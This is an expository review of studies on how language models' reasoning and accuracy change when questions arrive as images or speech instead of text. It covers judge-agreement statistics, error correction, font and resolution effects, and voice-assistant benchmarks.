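Thinking-token counts can detect reasoning that never appears in the visible reply, if the developer reports them. But they only measure how much the model generated, and a model could use a thousand tokens just to transcribe a photograph. The count also depends on the experimenter's settings. *OMHBench* (2025), a test of questions that require several steps across different input modalities, gave models with a reasoning mode a budget of 8,192 thinking tokens. If that budget were a strict cap, a model that needed 9,000 tokens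 for a typed question and 12,000 for a video would show the same count for both.

### Human and model judges

A reader can see that a transcript is not reasoning and that "30 ÷ 6 = 5 packs" is. Because reading thousands of outputs takes so long, researchers often have a language model judge them and compare its labels with a person's on a sample. They usually report how often the two agree, together with Cohen's kappa:

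κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Correcting for chance matters when one label is very common. Suppose 98.9% of a model's outputs contain reasoning, the rate Omni×R reports for Gemini 1.5 Pro on text. A judge that labelled every output "reasoning" would agree with a perfect reader 98.9% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

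Model judges can do well on related tasks. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) used Claude to judge whether the reasoning in text outputs was fully correct. Its labels matched a human reader's on 94.6% of 400 outputs (kappa 0.89). A second person labelled 50 of the outputs and agreed with the first reader on 96.0%. But the "not fully correct" label covers both answers with no justification and flawed derivations, so these figures do not measure how well the judge recognises missing steps.

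An AI judge's overall rate of agreement with humans can hide differences between the models it judges. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, used GPT-5.2 to judge whether models had described images correctly, and compared its labels with human ones. The labels matched for 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions. They differed for about 6 of 209 descriptions by LLaVA-1.6 and about 23 of 209 by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

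People also disagree more when the labels are finer. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two experts sorted 50 reasoning traces by the main heuristic used in each. Their kappa was only 0.37, lower than either expert's kappa with Claude. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) labelled 192,000 traces from text, vision and audio for 28 elements, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal. Labels like these describe reasoning much better than a word count does, but people should find it easier to agree on whether a model wrote any steps at all.

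Another test is whether the written reasoning is sufficient to reach the answer. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave a judge the question and the model's reasoning, but not the picture, and had it work out the answer. Five people did the same for 250 items, and the judge's answers matched theirs 83.3% of the time. This works for a question about a photograph, because the judge needs a written account of what the model saw. It would fail on the pens question, because the judge could do the division itself, so an answer with no reasoning would look well supported.

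### Sampling error and classification error

Flash's 23.4% on video comes from 1,400 questions. If the rule never made a mistake, the usual 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.234 × 0.766 / 1,400) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 points either way. The true rate for questions of this kind would then probably lie between 21.2% and 25.6%. Four times as many questions would halve the margin.

More questions do nothing about outputs that the rule misclassifies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic for model judges that mark answers right or wrong, and it applies equally to a rule that sorts outputs into "path" and "no path". Let θ be the true share of outputs with reasoning, q₁ the share of those that the rule recognises, and q₀ the share of outputs without reasoning that it correctly rejects. The rate that the rule reports will on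 average be

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

and solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Chen and colleagues report no error rates alongside their results. If, for example, the rule detects 95% of outputs with reasoning and correctly rejects 90% of those without, a reported rate of 23.4% would correspond to a true rate of 15.8%. The reported rate would be 7.6 points too high, an error more than three times the sampling margin. With 140,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points, but the error would stay the same.

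If the rule has the same error rates on text and video, its errors can make a loss of reasoning look smaller but cannot create the appearance of one. The measured drop equals the true drop multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.85 in this example, so Flash's measured drop of 65.7 points would correspond to a true drop of 77.3 points.

Counting output patterns can give a misleading comparison between text and image inputs if the error rates differ between the two. They are likely to differ, because a model is unlikely to transcribe a question that it received as text, or to report that it cannot read it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem when Mistral Large marked two models' answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 is one whose verdicts carry no information, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's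 answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could put the wrong model ahead with high apparent confidence. InternVL3-8B's transcripts of images create the same risk, because a word count that works for its replies to text would count them as reasoning.

Correcting the rate requires human labels, which add uncertainty. Suppose a researcher labels 200 of Flash's video outputs, 100 with reasoning and 100 without, and finds the error rates assumed above. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected 15.8% a margin of more than 6 points either way, about three times the sampling margin. Most of this margin comes from the labelled outputs without reasoning, because most of Flash's video outputs have none, so labelling more of them would help. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind and using the results to decide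 how to divide the remaining labels.

### Instructions, output limits and hidden thinking

Word counts, opening phrases and judges can all be used to detect missing steps, but even a perfect classifier cannot show whether the instruction or the image was responsible. If a prompt asks for only the final answer, a reply without steps may show that the model followed the instruction. A model may even interpret Sun and colleagues' instruction about the answer tags as a request for the answer alone.

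Qwen3-VL-8B's replies to images show how much the set-up can matter. On MMLU images, with the tag instruction and a limit of 1,024 tokens, its replies averaged 7.7 words. Sun and colleagues also tested it on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, college-level questions, with no extra instruction and a limit of 8,192 tokens. When the question was inside the image, its replies averaged 1,580.7 words. The questions also differed, so the set-up cannot account for the whole increase. But the model could clearly write at length about an image without a prompt to think step by step.

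A tight output limit cuts off the longest reasoning. It also makes some replies stop before the answer, and the Omni×R rule counts these as reasoning whatever they contain. A model that transcribes images but not text will reach the limit more often on images, and may do so before it starts to reason. Sun and colleagues raised the limit to 4,096 tokens when they asked models to transcribe and solve a problem in one reply. Limits on thinking tokens similarly hide the difference in reasoning length between hard and very hard questions.

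When a model thinks in a hidden stage, every measure based on its visible reply misses that reasoning. A marker count fails if the developer removes the markers before sending the reply. A token count would show that the model generated something, but not whether it reasoned. A judge can read a summary if the developer supplies one, but the summary may leave out steps or make them look tidier than they were.

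### What a sound measurement needs

A sound measurement starts with paired inputs. The researcher should keep the instructions identical and in the same form, such as typed text, so that only the form of the question changes. The output limit should also be the same, and high enough that few replies reach it. If a model has a separate thinking stage, the researcher should turn it off or report its token counts beside the results for the visible replies.

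People then need to hand-label a random sample of outputs for every combination of model and input modality, because a classifier that works for one may fail for another. Their written definition should settle cases like those in the invented table, especially reasons given after the answer. Refusals and cut-off replies need their own category. At least two people should label some of the same outputs, and the study should report their agreement, kappa and the classifier's two error rates.

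Studies should report accuracy separately for replies with and without reasoning steps. Sun and colleagues instead report the average length of correct and incorrect replies. On GSM8K images, Qwen3-VL-8B's correct replies averaged 6.7 words and its incorrect ones 2.4. This suggests that writing out steps helped, but it does not show how accurate the model was with and without them.

Giving a model the same questions as text and as images allows a closer comparison. A researcher can select the questions that the model solved as text while writing out its steps, then compare its accuracy on the image versions where it still wrote steps with its accuracy on those where it didn't. This excludes questions that the model could not solve in either form. But, as with Flash, the model may have dropped the steps mainly on images that it struggled to read, so the researcher also has to keep the image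 the same and change only whether the model writes out its steps.

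## Response lengths and errors when text is shown as an image

Sun and colleagues gave seven models 1,319 GSM8K problems, including the hiking problem that Qwen3-VL-8B solved as text but got wrong as an image. In March 2026 they concluded that models reason less when the input is an image, and that this lowers accuracy more than poor reading or missing knowledge does. Their evidence is good for Qwen3-VL-8B on arithmetic but weak for most of the other models and questions, and some of their figures are evidence against this conclusion.

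### Models, benchmarks and input modes

Six of the seven models have open weights: Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes (7 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, and Pixtral-12B. The seventh is OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Five of the seven benchmarks contain only text: GSM8K, MMLU, ARC, GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (164 short programming tasks). Sun and colleagues therefore made the images for these themselves. The other two come with real documents. QASPER asks about research papers, shown to the models as PDF pages, and SQuAD asks about Wikipedia articles, shown as screenshots.

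The models answered the questions in up to five input modes:

- Everything is typed.
- Everything, including the instruction, is in one image of black text on white, and the model receives nothing else.
- The question is in an image, but the instruction is typed.
- The model transcribes the image and answers in the same reply.
- The model transcribes the image in one call and answers from its transcript in another (extract-then-answer).

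None of these modes asked for step-by-step reasoning, and on GSM8K the typed and image-only versions carried the same instruction about answer tags.

### Reply length and accuracy on GSM8K

Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaged 617 characters when the problem was given as text and 32 when it was given as an image, which is barely enough for a number and its tags. Accuracy fell from 93.56% to 30.71%. The two hiking replies were therefore typical of this model.

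They were not typical of all seven models. Sun and colleagues say that most models wrote replies 8.6 to 85 times shorter for images than for text, but they give GSM8K lengths for only three. Qwen3-VL-8B's replies were about 19 times shorter for images and Pixtral's about 5 times shorter (22 characters for images and 115 for text), while InternVL3-8B wrote slightly more for images. Accuracy varied just as much. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

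| Model | All text | All in the image | Image, typed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 | 96.51 | 85.14 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.30 | 95.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 | 94.92 | 4.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 30.71 | 39.58 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 | 42.53 | 49.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48 | 24.79 | 20.24 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 8.11 | 4.93 |

When all the text was shown as an image, only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B scored clearly lower than they did with ordinary text input. GPT-5.2, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored almost the same either way.

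Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did badly in every column, though slightly better with images than with text. Pixtral's replies to text were so short that it probably skipped most of the working there too. Its replies to images were a fifth as long and no less accurate, but its accuracy with text was already very low.

Newer models don't always have a smaller gap between text and image input. On GSM8K, InternVL3-8B loses 35 points when the text is shown as an image, while the newer InternVL3.5-8B loses none. But Qwen3-VL-8B, the newer Qwen model, has the largest gap of any model tested.

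The gaps on the other text benchmarks are mostly small. The next table gives accuracy with text input minus accuracy with everything in the image, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model did better with the image.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.2 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.6 | 3.1 | −1.6 | −16.5 |
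| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.4 | 0.7 | 8.7 | −6.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 25.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.4 | −2.2 | 3.6 | −6.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | −4.9 | 22.9 | 4.0 | −8.5 |

Sun and colleagues mark 11 of the 35 comparisons, counting those on GSM8K, as statistically significant losses and 3 as significant gains. Only four losses exceed 20 points, all from three models. None of the HumanEval differences in the table is significant, since each problem is worth 0.6 points.

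### Where the instruction sits

Putting the whole prompt in an image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score by only 0.15 points. Moving the instruction back into text lowered it by another 90 points, to 4.47%, so the image alone did not cause the fall.

The wording also changed a little. The typed version began by telling the model to follow the instruction in the image, although the image in the printed example held only the maths problem. The same change lowered GPT-5.2's score by 11 points on GSM8K and from 100% to 71.3% on HumanEval. It can also help, as it raised InternVL3-8B's score on MMLU from 33.9% to 69.1%, above its score on text.

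A picture with a typed instruction resembles visual question answering, an older kind of test in which a model briefly answers a question about a photograph. Training on such data may have taught Qwen2.5-VL-32B to answer in a word or two whenever the input has this layout. But Sun and colleagues don't report how long the model's replies were, so it's also possible that the scoring program failed to find the answers in them.

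The same model can solve problems split between an image and typed text. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which adapts problems from GSM8K. They put the background of each problem in an image, typed the final question and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 93.1%, compared with 93.6% when everything was typed and 93.0% when the whole problem was in the image. Their prompt differs from Sun and colleagues' in several ways, but the request for steps seems the most likely reason the model scored better here.

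Lyu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *PixelWorld*, found a milder version of the layout problem in questions about tables. Models often did worse when the question was typed and the table was a picture than when both were typed or both were in the same picture. By default, the prompts for these questions did not ask for reasoning steps.

### What the coding of 5,245 errors shows

Sun and colleagues sorted the models' wrong answers by type to find out why the models failed. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers build categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance.

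GPT-5.2 proposed 415 labels from 1,000 errors, each shown with the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply. It then compared new errors with the existing labels, while a person approved or rejected every change, until 50 errors in a row produced no new label. A human expert grouped the labels into seven categories plus a miscellaneous one. These categories were then fixed and used to classify up to 150 errors for each pairing of model and benchmark, 5,245 in all.

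Calculation errors rose from 11.1% of all errors on text to 16.7% on images, and format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual errors and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues infer that images don't impair a model's knowledge or logic, but make it write out less of the working that would have let it catch arithmetic mistakes.

One of several problems with this inference is that a type of error can become more frequent even if its share of all errors stays the same. Qwen3-VL-8B got about 85 GSM8K problems wrong as text and about 914 wrong as images. If factual errors were 10% of each group, they would rise from about 8 on text to about 91 on images, which would mean the model used facts less reliably on images.

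The rise in calculation errors may also come from the mix of benchmarks. Strong models make few mistakes on typed GSM8K problems, so GSM8K accounts for few of the text errors but many more of the image errors. Because GSM8K errors are mostly calculation errors, the overall share of calculation errors can rise even if it stays the same within every benchmark. Sun and colleagues checked for this by comparing text and image errors within the same model and benchmark, using only cases with at least ten coded errors for each format. Format, incomplete and miscellaneous errors still differed significantly, but calculation errors did not.

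Bare answers, such as the 12 for the hiking image, are hard to classify because a misreading and an arithmetic slip look the same. The classification prompt assigns any error involving numbers to the calculation category. It has a category for misreading the question, but labels it "rarely used" and puts factual and reasoning errors at about 90% of cases. This procedure would miss most reading errors in short replies, so it can't show that reading errors are rare.

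Human and model labels agreed moderately on a sample of 50 errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.69 for Claude. Sun and colleagues report that labels differed most on the boundary between factual and reasoning errors.

### Whether missing steps cause the losses

Qwen3-VL-8B's results on GSM8K fit this explanation well. The model solved 94.77% of the problems when it worked from its own transcripts of the images, so it could read them. When it answered directly from the images, it wrote almost nothing, and training it on its own written solutions brought its accuracy back up to 92.72%. Its accuracy also fell most on tasks where working in steps matters most, and hardly at all on ARC, where it wrote only a few words even when the questions were given as text.

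InternVL3-8B is an exception, because it lost 35 points on GSM8K without writing any less. Some of the 142 words it wrote per image may have been transcription, as in many of its replies to MMLU images. But the hiking problem is 51 words long, so even if InternVL3-8B had copied out a problem of that length every time, it would have had about 90 words left for working. Qwen3-VL-8B used about as many in its correct solutions to typed problems (93.9).

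InternVL3-8B solved 87.87% of the problems from its own transcripts, ten points more than from the original text, so poor reading doesn't explain its loss in any simple way either. Like Claude 3 Opus in Omni×R, it could read the images and write at length, but did badly when it had to read and solve in one reply. It may have made more reading mistakes when it wasn't only transcribing, or reasoned less well from visual tokens than from text, but we can't tell which from the reply lengths.

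Showing the question as an image does not always shorten replies. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaged 1,512.4 words when the question was typed beside its picture and slightly more when the question was inside the picture. With the question inside the picture, its wrong replies averaged 2,149.3 words and its right ones 889.7, so its longest replies to these harder questions were usually wrong.

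GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B kept their accuracy when GSM8K problems were shown as images. Sun and colleagues don't report reply lengths for either model, so it is unknown whether they wrote out steps. They acknowledge that their evidence isn't fully causal, and that unfamiliar-looking images, poor perception and a habit of short answers could all contribute. Their title and conclusion are less cautious. "Reading, not thinking" describes Qwen3-VL-8B on arithmetic, but as a general explanation of the modality gap it goes beyond their evidence.

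### What happens when the prompt requests steps

If missing steps caused most of the gap, asking for steps should remove most of it. Van Sprang and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and asked for step-by-step reasoning every time. They turned off or minimised hidden thinking in the commercial models that had it. Each model also transcribed every image, and the main results include only questions whose letters and digits the model copied perfectly.

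On GSM-Symbolic, nine of the 15 models scored within about three points of their text accuracy when the problem was shown as an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 84.4% of the problems as text and 82.1% as images. In Sun and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, where it was not asked for steps, it solved only about 20% to 25% in either form. The problem sets are not identical, but a difference this large suggests that the model scored low in those tests because it answered directly, for text as well as images.

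The other six models lost between 6 and 29 points on images despite the request and their perfect transcripts.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic, text (%) | GSM-Symbolic, image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 79.4 | 50.5 |
| Phi-4 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 66.9 | 48.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 82.2 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 15.5 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 67.3 | 60.9 |

van Sprang and colleagues recorded accuracy and whether a model's answers agreed, not whether it had written any steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may have ignored the request, as its older relative Gemini 1.5 Flash did in Omni×R. It may also have run into the limit of 1,024 tokens. Its gap disappeared on another of their tests, 150 newly written puzzles with equations such as 2A + B = 15, where the limit was twice as high. There it solved 49.3% as images and 42.7% as text.

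Nine models scored higher on these puzzles with text and six with images, and several of the differences amount to one or two puzzles. The paper's conclusion that models inherently do better with text is therefore too strong.

Similar average accuracy can also hide differences on individual questions. GPT-5-mini solved 95.1% of the GSM-Symbolic problems when they were shown as text and 94.1% when they were shown as images. But of the problems it solved in at least one of the three forms, it failed 7.0% in another.

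The results in *PixelWorld* are less encouraging. Lyu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step on MMLU-Pro, and it still lost more than 25 points when the questions were shown as images. It lost fewer than five points on GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding, although the prompts for those did not ask for steps. This study also measured only accuracy. In Omni×R, where the prompt also requested steps, GPT-4o lost 11.4 points on MMLU-Pro images. Lyu and colleagues added visual noise to imitate a camera, which probably explains some of the difference.

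### Evidence from multiplication

In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as speech. Multiplication problems contain very little to misread, and in separate checks the models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form.

They measured the difficulty of each problem by its arithmetic load:

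C = (total number of digits) × (number of digits that are not zero)

For 47 × 36, C is 4 × 4 = 16. Each model's figure is the estimated load at which its accuracy falls to 50%, so higher is better.

| Model | Typed numerals | Numerals in an image | Number words in an image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 49.8 | 49.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 75.1 | 74.3 | – |
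| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 60.6 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 61.9 | 50.8 | – |

The form of the input made little difference for most models. The main exceptions were GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which did worse when an image spelled the numbers out in words. Balter and colleagues attribute these losses to errors in computation, because the models could read the numbers.

The researchers did not record how often the models wrote out their working, but one of their measurements bears on whether an image discourages it. For two Qwen3-VL models, they calculated the average loss per token of various reply openings, which is lower when the model assigns the words a higher probability. For an opening that began "Let me solve this multiplication problem step by step", the 30-billion-parameter model's loss was 7.53 after a typed problem and 4.50 after an image. The 235-billion-parameter model's loss was 4.91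 after a typed problem and 4.19 after an image.

So this step-by-step opening was more likely after an image than after text, whereas a general tendency to reason less after images would make it less likely. It was unlikely in both cases, since a loss of 4.50 corresponds to an average probability of about 1% per token. The models could also have begun their working in many other ways. Still, these models are larger relatives of Qwen3-VL-8B, which showed the clearest drop in written reasoning, and the measurement gives no sign of a similar drop in them.

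Gemini 3.1 Pro produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models in the study and made no mistakes in any form up to a load of 100. Its accuracy began to fall only at a load of about 360, as in 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. The longer responses may have helped, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a stronger model than most of the others.

### The same models, different gaps

GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B seem to lose almost no accuracy when GSM8K questions are shown as images, but they lost much more on *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark presents 1,500 questions both as typed text and as images. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 11.7 points when the questions became images, and InternVL3.5-8B's fell by 9.1. Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of more than 30 models but did not measure their reasoning.

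The subject matter explains only part of this. A third of the questions have no picture and seem to come from MMLU, which Sun and colleagues also used. On those questions, GPT-5.2 fell from 83.2% to 70.2% and InternVL3.5-8B from 71.2% to 57.6%. In Sun and colleagues' test on all of MMLU, the same models lost 1.4 and 2.2 points. The two studies used different questions, rendering and prompts, any of which could be responsible for the difference. A model's modality gap in one study is therefore a poor guide to its gap in another.

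Liu and colleagues blame limited perceptual robustness, meaning that models have trouble reliably reading text in images. As evidence, they report that scores rose when the models received transcripts of the images made by a separate program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. InternVL3.5-8B's score rose from 50.2% to 56.9%, close to its 59.3% on the original text. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, compared with 59.1% on the original text.

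This result fits the missing-steps explanation equally well. Giving the model typed text means it doesn't have to read the image, but it also turns the question back into text, which may be what prompts the model to reason. Extract-then-answer tests are more informative when the model writes the transcript itself, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because they at least show that it can read the image.

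Models that reason at length also lost accuracy in *VISTA-Bench* when text was shown as an image. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which was trained to reason before answering, lost 1.3 points on questions about what a picture shows and 13.3 on questions that require reasoning about it. Liu and colleagues suggest that small reading errors grow as the model builds on them over several steps. If so, writing out more steps would not help much.

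### Fonts and resolution

Part of the variation comes from how the text looks. Sun and colleagues redrew their images in white on black, in a monospaced font, and in a font that imitates handwriting. Accuracy changed by as much as 38 points, and 38 of the 60 comparisons with the default style were significant. Only the handwriting font lowered accuracy on average.

The models could read the handwriting. When transcribing 50 images from each of three benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B got between 0.9% and 6.1% of the words wrong. They were not significantly more likely to give a wrong answer on images they transcribed with more errors. In 15 of the 300 attempts, the model followed the instruction about answer tags inside the image instead of transcribing it.

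Qwen3-VL-8B also answered 48% of 50 handwritten GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 30.71% of all 1,319 in the default font. With so few handwritten problems, the margin of error on the 48% is about 14 points either way. If the difference is real, the font may have changed how the model replied as well as what it could read. Reply lengths for each font would help settle this, but Sun and colleagues don't give them.

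van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font. Most of their models stayed within two points across a plain font, a monospaced one and a cursive one. Sun and colleagues put the disagreement down to measurement, saying that they measured accuracy while van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency. But the two-point figure is for accuracy too. More likely reasons are that van Sprang and colleagues used different fonts, tested them only on MMLU, counted only images that the model had transcribed perfectly, and asked for steps. If an odd font makes a model skip its working, a request for steps could hide the effect.

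In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu and colleagues found little difference among standard fonts, but a brush-script font lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 68.5% to 64.5%. Very small text also lowered accuracy. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the accuracy gap between plain text and text shown as an image was 3.1 percentage points overall, 7.7 with 9-point text, and almost zero with larger text.

Resolution affects accuracy mainly when it is low. Sun and colleagues found that most of the models they tested kept their accuracy on ARC at half the original image scale but lost it quickly below that. InternVL3.5-8B, which adjusts its processing to the image's resolution, was unaffected. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of van Sprang and colleagues' images perfectly at 200 dots per inch and 57.4% at 50, although people could read the images at both resolutions.

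### Real documents

Sun and colleagues also argue that models struggle mainly with artificial images, because their training included many real pages but few plain renderings. On QASPER, every model they tested did better with PDF pages than with the text of the same papers. GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.92% with text to 77.25% with PDF pages.

However, most of that gain came from showing the text as an image, and little came from the realistic look of the pages. GPT-5.2 still scored 70.88% when the papers' text was rendered as plain images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 37.71% with text, 71.36% with plain images and 76.14% with PDF pages. This suggests that something about the long typed version was hard for the models.

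The results also depend on the scoring method. When GPT-5 graded the answers, InternVL3-8B's score rose from 44.02% to 54.43% with PDF pages. Its F1 score, an older measure based on the words an answer shares with the reference answer, fell from 17.78 to 13.07.

On SQuAD, by contrast, models did better with artificial images than with real ones. Five of the six models in the main comparison scored 3.5 to 14 points lower with Wikipedia screenshots than with text. With plain images of the original passages and a typed instruction, the seven models scored an average of 5.1 points higher than with text.

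The screenshots differ from the text in places because Wikipedia's editors have rewritten some passages since they were collected for SQuAD. For a question about when King George's War took place, both versions of the article give the 1740s, but the wording around the date differs. Other screenshots cut off part of the page or include tables that the text leaves out. With only 100 questions, a few such mismatches could account for several points.

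## Observations of deployed reasoning models and voice assistants

Many of the models in the image experiments had no thinking stage or ran with it turned off. In commercial products, developers decide when a model may think and how soon it must reply. These choices matter most in voice assistants, where a long silence spoils the conversation. Tests of voice assistants have produced some of the widest reported performance gaps between typed and spoken questions.

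### Typed and spoken questions in VERA

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), adapted 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks for a synthetic voice to read aloud. The questions include 115 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 161 graduate-level science questions and 1,000 short factual questions. Of the other two sets, one covers facts that are hard to find on the web, and the other covers details from a long document, which the models receive as text. Language models removed questions that needed a diagram or required the listener to remember too much, and rewrote the rest for speech, for example by changing "2024" to "twenty twenty-four". The average mathematics problem takes 44 seconds to hear.

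The results cover 12 voice systems, counting one model twice (with and without thinking) and including the researchers' own system, LiveAnswer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these systems and for models that received the questions as text. "Effort" is the setting for how long GPT-5 thinks before it replies.

| Model | Input | Mathematics | Science | Factual | Average, all five sets | Seconds to first response |
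|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime | Speech | 6.1 | 13.0 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash audio | Speech | 3.5 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 0.9 |
| LiveAnswer | Speech | 59.1 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 10.4 | 21.7 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, low effort | Text | 74.8 | 42.2 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, high effort | Text | 63.5 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 37.4 | 38.5 | 31.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |

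GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model, scored 68.7 points below GPT-5 on mathematics but only 20.9 points below it on factual questions. Lin, Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that voice systems lose the most performance on questions that need several steps.

GPT-4o's results suggest that the lack of a separate thinking stage, rather than speech, may explain this pattern. GPT-4o has no such stage, and with typed questions it scored 64.4 points below GPT-5 on mathematics and 10.8 points below on factual questions. Almost the same pattern therefore appears between two text models. GPT-realtime solved only five fewer mathematics problems than GPT-4o.

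Lin, Hu and colleagues say they "cannot isolate the causal impact of modality alone" because the systems they compare differ in design and training. They considered typing the questions into the voice models but decided against it because those models are built for fast replies even when the input is text. Their comparison is a sensible way to measure what users lose by speaking to a voice assistant instead of typing to the best text model. The comparison they rejected would have been a better way to measure the effect of speech itself. Because GPT-realtime is built to reply quickly to both typed and spoken questions, any difference in its scores would have come from the form of the input.

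The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash are a closer match but still differ by 33.9 points on mathematics. But the text version took almost 27 seconds to start its reply, while the audio version took less than one second. The text version probably spent most of that time thinking.

VERA measures accuracy and delay, not whether a model reasoned step by step. Its scores are consistent with voice models skipping their reasoning, but don't show this directly.

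### Why speech might cut reasoning short

Lin, Hu and colleagues compare text generation to drafting and speech to a live performance. A text model can try an approach, find a mistake and change course before it answers. A voice model has to start talking almost at once to keep the conversation going, and it cannot take back what it has said. If it starts with the wrong approach, the rest of the answer tends to follow it. It also has to produce natural-sounding speech while it works on the problem.

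Neither voice models nor text models can erase tokens they have generated. Text models correct themselves by generating more tokens before they commit to an answer, and GPT-5 does this before its reply begins. A voice model could do the same if its developer let it stay silent for longer or talk about something else in the meantime.

Lin, Hu and colleagues tested Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, with and without its thinking mode. Thinking raised the average delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, while average accuracy went from 1.7% to 1.5%. They conclude that extra thinking time hardly helps, but the model solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode and fewer than 5% of the science questions, so it was probably too weak for thinking to make much difference.

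LiveAnswer is a system built to test what happens when one model reasons and another talks. A speech recogniser transcribes the question and passes the text to GPT-5. While GPT-5 works, Llama 3.3, a faster model, turns GPT-5's progress into a running explanation, which a synthetic voice reads out. If GPT-5 takes too long, Llama fills the gap with remarks such as "I'm still thinking about this".

LiveAnswer solved 59.1% of the mathematics problems, closing more than three-quarters of the gap between GPT-realtime and GPT-5. Lin, Hu and colleagues stress the remaining 15.7 points and see them as evidence of a deeper conflict between speaking in real time and reasoning. But they also say that Llama's narration introduced most of the errors, which is a fault in how this system reports its answers. GPT-5 solved 63.5% of the typed problems at high effort, only 4.4 points more than LiveAnswer.

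LiveAnswer shows that a spoken question can get a well-reasoned answer if a strong text model has time to work on it. The wait before the first sound was 10.5 seconds, most of it for speech recognition. Because GPT-5 received no audio in this arrangement, the result doesn't show whether a model reasons less when the input is speech.

### Voice systems that score above 90%

Voice models do much better on Big Bench Audio. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced this benchmark in *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). The Chinese edition of the company's methodology, *语音到语音基准测试方法论*, describes 1,000 recorded questions in four categories, read by 23 synthetic voices. In one category, the model must judge whether an argument is logically valid, so a model that guesses gets about half of those questions right.

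StepFun trained Step-Audio-R1 to reason before answering. In the company's *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (November 2025), the model scored 98.7% when replying in text, compared with 96.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A real-time version that replied in speech scored 96.1%.

GPT-realtime scored 83% in the same report, so it can answer many spoken questions that call for logic. It solved only 6.1% of VERA's mathematics problems, but these AIME problems are far harder, and GPT-4o did badly on them even as text. A voice model's score therefore depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the effect of speech.

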